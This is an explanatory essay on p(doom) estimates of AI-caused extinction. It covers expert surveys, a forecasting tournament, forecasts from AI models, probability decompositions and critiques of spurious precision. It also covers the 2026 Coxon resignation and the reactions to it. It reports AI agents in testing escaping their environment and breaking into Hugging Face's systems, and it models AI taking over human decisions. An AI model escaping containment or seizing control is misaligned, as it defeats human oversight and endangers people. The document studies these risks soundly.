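In another, conditional question, the survey's respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and then divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst effect was again 5%. *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces the wording on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet on future events. Manifold's users gave a 69% chance that the median would be higher in the next survey.

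AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports secondhand that the median for extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10%, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming in October 2025. In a different survey, released in November 2026, more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This is a judgement about policy that someone could reach with a p(doom) of 1% or of 50%.

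The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports on a public event about AI risk at Harvard. The audience, who had chosen to attend, answered a version of the main question before the discussion began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

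Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to explain such gaps between p(doom) figures. Many were highly skilled at machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. The experts tended to fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low figures, and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but worried people are also more likely to learn them, so it is hard to determine from the survey which comes first.

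### The persuasion tournament

Surveys record what people think before anyone argues with them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether months of argument would bring two groups closer to agreement. The 169 participants were 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* is an 80,000 Hours interview about the tournament with the institute's research director.

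Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organizers mixed the two groups in the same teams, and finally they showed each team another team's written reasoning. The organizers paid for good arguments as well as good forecasts.

The tournament's organizers had difficulty rewarding accuracy, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For distant events, they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and could score those predictions immediately. Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, also has difficulty rewarding accuracy about extinction. Growiec and Prettner quote a caveat that its users can safely predict survival, since "points won't matter if everybody dies".

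| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The organizers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. These figures come from the end of the tournament, so after months of being paid to persuade each other, the AI experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Individual estimates differed far more. Among participants who gave extinction from AI any chance, the 5% with the highest estimates put it at 37% or more.

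The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they considered AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Which threat they ranked higher therefore depended on the number of deaths specified in the question.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, 11 people skeptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The two sides disagreed strongly about the risk this century. But when the question covered the next thousand years, and included major population declines or very low well-being as well as extinction, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would do serious harm and how bad it would be.

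### Forecasts from AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting forecasts from AI models for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard it updates every week. Four leading models each search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation, and the institute publishes the median. Catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of humanity, with AI as the immediate cause.

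On September 10 the four models' median forecast was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models' median for 2050 is three times the human experts' 2%. Harford gives less than 5% for 2050, perhaps from a later update, so anyone who quotes the dashboard should include the date.

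The institute also asks what would happen if AI improved faster than expected. Each model forecasts how capable the best AI will be in six months, then assumes the true result is at the upper end of its forecast range. On that assumption, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

The case for asking models is that they have become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, one matched the superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill fades on other kinds of question, beginning with conditional ones.

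### Multiplying the steps

Instead of adopting someone else's figure, a person can try to calculate one from the probabilities of separate steps. Bengio did this in 2023, when he gave a probability of about 20% that AI "turns out catastrophic". He started with a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a chance above 50% that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. The product is more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else, such as the chance that the attack would fail.

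Growiec and Prettner break the problem into four probabilities:

- *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a chosen period.
- *p*₂ is the chance that this AI takes over the important decisions, if it arrives.
- *p*₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, if it takes over.
- *p*₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when circumstances change.

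Doom, which for them includes permanent disempowerment, can come about in two ways. Either the AI has bad goals from the start, or its goals are good at first and go wrong later. So

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Leaving out the second route would make the estimate one-third too low.

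People with very different beliefs can arrive at the same total. Suppose a second person sets *p*₁ at 100%, *p*₂ and *p*₃ at 30%, and *p*₄ at 50%. The two routes then contribute 9% and 10.5%, again about 20% in total. The first person thinks the technology may not arrive in time to matter, while the second is certain that it will but expects people to stay in charge. The second would probably want quite different precautions.

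Growiec and Prettner know of no expert who has estimated all four numbers. They picked values that reproduce the p(doom) figures of well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. Their table therefore shows what someone with a given p(doom) might believe, but it isn't evidence for any particular p(doom).

The total is very sensitive to the inputs. This simpler chain has a single route and ends in literal extinction. Two imaginary people disagree moderately about every step.

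| Step, if the earlier steps have happened | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people arrives | 90% | 50% |
| It takes over the important decisions | 60% | 35% |
| Its goals conflict with human flourishing | 50% | 30% |
| Humanity dies out instead of surviving without power | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of extinction (the product) | 10.8% | 1.05% |

Each of the less worried person's answers is at least half as large as the other's, but the product is only about a tenth as large. With four steps, reducing each answer by 44% is enough to divide the result by ten. The result also depends on how doom is defined. If permanent loss of power counts as doom, both people can leave out the last step, and the same beliefs give 27% and 5.25%.

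Each answer must assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely mainly because the technology may never arrive should count that doubt only in the first row, because counting it again in the second would make the product too small.

### Starting from the arguments

In the October 2026 essay where he calculated that mathematicians might save eight million expected lives, Timothy Gowers also set out to learn how worried he should be about extinction by going through the arguments. He had agreed to advise the new institute because he didn't know and wanted to find out. He says he isn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular position. He notes that in some circles, a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years is not an extreme view.

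He sorts the debate into layers. The bottom layer is the objections people raise when they first think about the subject. The next layer is the common replies, followed by the replies to those, and so on. He admits that his own objections came from the bottom layer until recently, including in January 2025, when he and Yudkowsky recorded a three-hour conversation that was never released. His main argument then was roughly that an AI would have to want to kill us, and it isn't clear that an AI wants anything.

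Growiec and Prettner make the common reply that an AI can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile if it is powerful and pursues goals that compete with ours, for example by using ever more of a limited supply of energy. Someone who finds this convincing should raise their estimate for the third step in the table, but the argument gives no basis for choosing between raising it from 30% to 35% and raising it to 90%.

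## Whether the figures are more precise than the evidence allows

A reader can find the arguments about AI takeover convincing and still not know whether to put the probability at 3% or 30%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody knows, and that governments should ignore such figures. They object to *spurious precision*, where a figure looks more exact or better founded than the evidence allows. Hubinger's ">10%" isn't very exact, since it covers everything from 10% to near certainty, so the objection to it must be that it looks better founded than it is.

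Their argument has five premises:

1. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability only with similar past cases, a reliable model, or a record of good forecasts.
3. AI has never caused human extinction, and no past event is similar enough to stand in for it.
4. Nobody has a reliable model of how likely AI is to cause it.
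5. Nobody can have a record that shows skill at this kind of forecast.

They conclude that no existing estimate of the chance of extinction from AI can justify a policy. They do not object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately.

### Past cases and models

A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by 20%, which would still make it good enough for insurance. Similar cases are harder to find in politics. When people were forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties.

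People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three comparisons because none of them bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that this case differs from the Greek one only in degree.

It is sometimes possible to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate the chance that one will because they have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The third premise therefore depends on the fourth.

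Harford hopes for something similar with AI. The dashboard that collects forecasts from AI models also covers smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, and he thinks we might learn about the larger risks from smaller ones because people can observe them. This works with asteroids because the same physics governs rocks of every size, but nobody has shown that AI accidents follow such a pattern. Companies will also presumably try to fix whatever caused a small accident, so a run of small accidents could make a large one less likely.

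### Can a good record justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the common practice of trusting a forecaster's unexplained predictions on the basis of a good record. They argue that someone who is good at predicting elections has shown no skill at predicting whether aliens will land. They also think ordinary scoring can't reveal when a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 60% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If an event with a true chance of one in a million doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of the true chance scores practically zero. The scores are almost the same, even though the 1% forecast was too high by a factor of 10,000.

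Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to give the more accurate forecaster a 95% chance of the better Brier score. The number is so large partly because only one in a hundred of their hypothetical events has a true chance below 1%. A test that used only very unlikely events would reveal the exaggeration with far fewer forecasts. Someone who gives 1% to each of 500 independent events expects about five to happen, and if the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will. But forecasting 500 unlikely coups and earthquakes well still wouldn't establish skill at forecasting AI.

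The 2022 persuasion tournament offers some evidence. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those were about AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
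| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Unlikely things happen, and these four results are not independent, since all of them depend on how fast AI improved in the same few years. Still, both groups clearly expected slower progress in AI. They were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

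Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rule of predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term dangers. This is good evidence for the fifth premise, because a government that wanted to follow the tournament's best forecasters wouldn't know whether to worry more or less.

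Earlier and later tests also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts for a later 18-month period. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

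The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, it seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He and most other forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

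Todd's ranking of the groups is rough because he chose which forecasts to score and some were his own, but it agrees with the tournament. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" in which methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. As recently as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

These results strengthen one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case and weaken another. In 2024 they advised governments to use forecasts of AI milestones instead of extinction, because milestones are neither unique nor rare. People have turned out to be bad at forecasting milestones too. But Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that estimates of the danger were too high, partly because people already worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and they said that anyone who used the estimates should trust superforecasters over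 AI experts. Superforecasters have been less accurate than the experts about the speed of AI progress, which they underestimated.

Faster AI progress gives someone reason to raise a low p(doom) if it was low because they thought powerful AI was far away, but much less reason if they expect AI to become very powerful and people to stay in charge of it.

### "A hunch with a percent sign"

Hubinger's post brought the objection to a much wider audience. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She says it isn't a statistic, because nobody has measured or calculated anything, and that a famous expert's number rests only on the expert's reputation. A week after the post, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) made a similar complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He says that journalists and others who hear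 "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate. He writes that epidemiologists forecasting COVID could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has anything comparable for AI. He adds that Hubinger left college only in 2019.

The usual reply is that a degree of belief doesn't need a frequency. A person can be 70% sure that a candidate will win an election that will happen only once. One can test how well people do this by collecting the different events they called 70% likely and checking whether about 70% of them happened.

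This answers Shendruk's complaint that p(doom) isn't a statistic, since a credence isn't meant to be one. It does little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely agree that people may assign probabilities to unique events. They say their objection is empirical, because there is too little evidence in this case to make the probability any good. Gold, too, accepts that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he wants AI researchers to stop announcing the probabilities in public.

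Shendruk also says that averaging experts' answers only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". On the tournament's short-range questions, the group's median was much more accurate than the typical participant, by about one standard deviation. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If everyone underestimates how fast AI will improve, as in the tournament, the average will be an underestimate too.

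### Numbers or words?

Gold thinks people can warn others about AI without making up a probability. Herman Kahn also considered whether to use numbers, in the preface to *On Thermonuclear War*. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn wrote that some people were very suspicious of calculations "and correctly so", but that analyses without numbers were no less misleading. Kahn valued numbers for conveying intuitions accurately but knew that they looked too certain, so he tried to surround his with words such as "might", "about" and "neighborhood of".

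The Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 shows what can go wrong without numbers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable and approved the invasion.

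*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tells this story and then tests how much information is lost by using vague language. Many intelligence officers thought none was. A leading textbook for analysts suggested that an analyst who says 70% instead of 60% is only expressing more conviction.

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would explode a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands, for example three for low, medium and high confidence. They then replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its band and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

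| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal bands, matching official US intelligence terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9%, not statistically significant | 40.4% |
| Three bands | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands | 31.4% | 562% |

Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to two bands raised their error by 142% on the median question. Such percentage increases are so large partly because the superforecasters' errors were small to begin with.

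So numbers did carry information that words would have lost. For ordinary forecasters, most of the gain came from using seven categories instead of two or three, and exact percentages added very little. The volunteers didn't try to be very exact either, since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of 5%. The study therefore supports saying "about 10%" instead of "a serious risk", but it gives little reason to say 12% instead of 10%.

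The finding by Friedman and colleagues may not apply to p(doom) at all. The volunteers in their study made forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the researchers say their data can't show what happens with forecasts several years ahead. The volunteers' questions were also resolved during the study, which gave them feedback that someone estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 won't get.

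Many p(doom) figures are close to zero, where precise forecasts can be less accurate than rounded ones. When the researchers looked only at forecasts from 0% to 14%, rounding them all to about 7% slightly improved the median accuracy of forecasters as a group. The improvement was larger (7.5%) under a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasters for being nearly certain and wrong. Superforecasters still lost accuracy. Rounding probably helped the group because ordinary forecasters were too confident that unlikely things wouldn't happen. Someone with no forecasting record who gives human extinction from AI a 0.1% chance may be making the same mistake.

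Even so, rounding would hide some large disagreements about AI. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. In official intelligence language, both would be "remote".

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers help much, because people interpret the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But people noticed the disagreement only because she gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, listeners might have assumed she thought the risk was tiny.

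### Does refusing to give a number avoid the problem?

Some defenders of p(doom) say that people who act have to take a view of the odds, whether or not they write it down. Suppose that delaying a new AI model would cost $100 billion, and that the delay would prevent a catastrophe worth $100 trillion if one were otherwise going to happen. Someone who compares expected costs should accept the delay if the probability *p* of the catastrophe satisfies

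*p* × $100 trillion > $100 billion,

which means if *p* is above 0.1%. An official who compares costs in this way and rejects the delay is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

This gives only an upper limit, which depends on how well the delay works. If the delay would prevent just one such catastrophe in a hundred, the official could think the risk was nearly 10% and still reject the delay. People also reject policies for reasons unrelated to expected costs.

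Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the problem by recommending policies that suit many estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied beneath their essay that governments should also make sure the policies would do good if the risk were high. The reader also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. To know that, they would have to compare the risk with and without restrictions, and they have no past cases or reliable model for either.

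Critics who don't examine reasons the estimates might be too low could defend that omission by saying that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. Someone who thinks building superintelligence endangers everyone else will want the builders to carry it, and better forecasting wouldn't settle that disagreement.

### What the number hides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom people often cite for his very high p(doom), dislikes the term. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he compares the number to an astrological sign because people use it to show who they are. He says that most people who give a p(doom) have never had the training to make it meaningful, and that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen.

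Harford tells a story about a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. Their forecast could have been perfect and still useless, because customers were about to want laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a p(doom) could be just as accurate and give a government no idea what to prevent.

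Yudkowsky's first complaint is that the chance of doom depends on what people do. Suppose that someone puts the chance of extinction at 30% if companies keep racing to build superintelligence and at 1% if governments stop them, and thinks that governments have a 70% chance of stopping them. The overall figure is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% = 9.7%.

This person will say "about 10%". If governments hear that, decide that 10% is tolerable and let the race go on, the risk rises to 30%.

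Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the same point about asteroids. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, people would try to divert it. Someone sure the attempt would succeed could put the chance of extinction near zero, but that low estimate would be a terrible reason to cancel the attempt.

Yudkowsky suggests that people instead ask one another, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Several people in the thread found this no clearer. One asked whose policy this would be, and another pointed out that any policy leaves some probability of extinction, so someone still has to say what probability is low enough. A third said it would be crazy never to give an overall estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, but found it most useful to estimate the risk separately for different precautions and different facts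 about the AI.

Those separate estimates answer Yudkowsky's first complaint, but they are harder to make and to check. People can observe only what happens after the policy a government actually chooses. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

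### What the nuclear casualty models left out

Kahn had blast measurements and census data for his death tolls, but he didn't think this made them exact. He wrote that even with tested missiles the results of attacks "are not really mathematically predictable", and that nobody could accurately calculate the probability of extreme results.

American officials later gave several estimates for a Soviet attack on military targets only. In March 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a limited attack might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. He never explained where those numbers came from. In September he said an attack on missile silos would kill about a million people and an attack on bomber bases about 500,000. The senators asked for an outside review, and the reviewers found that the Pentagon had assumed that city dwellers knew where the fallout shelters were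 and that the shelters held supplies for 30 days. In July 1975 the Pentagon raised its estimate to between 3.2 million and 16.3 million deaths, partly because it assumed a larger attack.

Working outside the government, Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986) recalculated the toll of a similar attack as 13 million to 34 million in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*. They thought earlier estimates of deaths from blast and burns were probably low "by a large factor", mainly because of fire.

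Virtually all government calculations appear to have used the death rates at Hiroshima. Analysts estimated the blast strength at each distance from a larger bomb, then applied the share of people who had died at Hiroshima where the blast was equally strong. That share included deaths from burns. But the Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons, while many Soviet warheads yielded about a megaton, nearly 70 times as much. The physicist Theodore Postol argued that a megaton explosion over a city would start so many fires at once that they would merge, with gale-force winds and suffocating gases, before people could get out.

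The fire at Hiroshima had a radius of about 2 kilometers. Daugherty and colleagues considered fires with radii of 8 to 15 kilometers for a one-megaton bomb and assumed that everyone inside would die, except in the outermost 2 kilometers, where half would. For attacks with 100 such bombs, this model gave 1.5 to 4.1 times as many deaths as the older one, with a maximum of 56 million. It gave fewer injuries because many people who were injured in the older model died in the fire in this one.

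The choice of model matters most for smaller wars, which are in the upper rows of Kahn's table, where his case for preparation was strongest. It would hardly matter in an all-out attack, since almost everyone in the cities would die under either model.

Neither model included deaths from starvation, disease or exposure, which Daugherty and colleagues thought could equal or outnumber the direct deaths. In the early 1980s, more than twenty years after Kahn published his table, scientists also warned of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests, even in countries far from the war.

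The nuclear estimates show that a figure can be both falsely precise and too low. Gold worries that a made-up probability will frighten people, but Schlesinger's estimate of 25,000 casualties made a limited nuclear war sound bearable. Outsiders were able to correct the later estimates because the Pentagon had to state what it had assumed about shelters and the attack. Someone who estimates p(doom) by intuition gives critics no such assumptions to examine, which is a good reason to break the estimate into steps, even if each one is a guess.

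### How "within the next decade" became "by 2030"

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, gave no probability. Axios quotes him as writing on September 8, 2026, that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed and added a figure of more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. Fortune and several other outlets reported this correctly.

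Others mix up the two statements. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and credits both to Coxon, although the article quotes each man accurately. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, gives Hubinger's deadline to Coxon and leaves out the probability. Shendruk quotes Hubinger exactly, but a few lines later describes his words as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

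The number changed less than its qualifications, some of which the articles dropped while adding others. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than", and its summary adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's sentence doesn't contain. The summary of Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) says that some experts inside the companies "privately fear" a double-digit risk. Coxon had said, without giving a figure, that colleagues expressed fear in private, and Hubinger had given his figure in public.

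If the risk is the same every year, the headline's change of date more than doubled the danger that Hubinger had described. A 10% chance over ten years comes to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the ten years.

Kahn had hoped that words like "about" and "might" would keep readers from taking his numbers too literally. They are weak protection, because headline writers can cut them and keep the number. But anyone can catch the mistake about 2030 by comparing the headline with Hubinger's post, which gives a figure and a time period. If he had written only that he was very worried, a headline could have exaggerated his view just as badly, and nobody could have proved the headline wrong.

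## Objections to people who state the odds of extinction and keep building

Evan Hubinger thought the technology Anthropic was building had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, and he went on working there. This raised an obvious question about the company, whatever the basis for his estimate.

### The resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He said executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately."

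Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". After giving his figure, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Axios reported.

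Coxon's post had more than 100 million views by the next morning. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with nearly the same complaint, his post got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mostly to timing, because most Americans had turned against building data centers by the time Coxon posted. People also had something concrete to fear after an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

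Politicians responded within two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Some journalists were irritated with Coxon. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he named no dangerous project, showed no documents and proposed no law. She quoted another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon had revealed nothing that the companies were hiding. Coxon more or less agreed. He was accusing the companies of something they did openly. He told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected competition to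 make companies cut corners.

In an interview with Fortune that Friday, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stop AI development if he had to, whatever his investors thought (Shontell 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

The next day Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could, he feared, take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He made clear that pacing didn't mean halting. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs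 hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

### The argument from consent

Coxon also argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Put together with his remark about gambling, this gives a moral argument:

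1. Hubinger believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years.
2. Nobody may impose so large a risk of death on other people without their consent.
3. Anthropic's work adds to the risk, and the people at risk haven't consented to it.
4. So if Hubinger's estimate is right, Anthropic must stop.

A critic can use this argument without believing the 10%, because it depends only on whether Anthropic's conduct fits what its own staff believe. Doubts about whether anyone can estimate such a probability don't defeat it, since people have to act on the beliefs they have, including shaky ones.

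The second premise has to be that the risk of extinction is far too large to impose on people without their consent. If every risk needed consent, nobody could run a city, because drivers put pedestrians in slight danger every day without asking them.

Unanimous consent is also impossible when eight billion people are at risk. The usual substitute is for an elected government to set a limit and send inspectors. People who live beside a nuclear power station don't each agree to it, but they can vote for the politicians who appoint the regulator. Amodei accepts some of this, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". On the day his essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that could block unsafe models. But Anthropic is still building its models while it asks for them to be regulated.

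One might argue instead that people would consent if they understood the benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal reason to weigh the harm of delay.

A rough calculation shows how much the benefits could justify. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that powerful AI would end all death the moment it arrived, which goes far beyond anything Amodei claims. Each year of delay would then cost 60 million lives. One percentage point of extinction risk costs 82 million expected lives, counting only people alive now. A year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than

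60 million ÷ 82 million = 0.73 percentage points.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If he is right, and the risk is anywhere near 10%, waiting is well worth it even on these absurdly generous assumptions about what AI can cure. The same calculation also counts against never building AI, since the harm from delay keeps growing and the risk can't fall below zero.

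### What other industries tolerate

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, compares the odds of extinction that AI leaders give with the limits that regulators set for nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one chance in 10,000 per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, or a hundred times that limit. Core damage is also a much smaller disaster than extinction. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the accident killed nobody at the time.

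The guidance for designing airliners starts from a target of about one catastrophe caused by system failures in every ten million hours of flight. At that rate, a person who spent ten years in the air, or nearly 88,000 hours, would run a risk of slightly under 1%. Hubinger's figure is more than ten times as high and applies to everyone on Earth.

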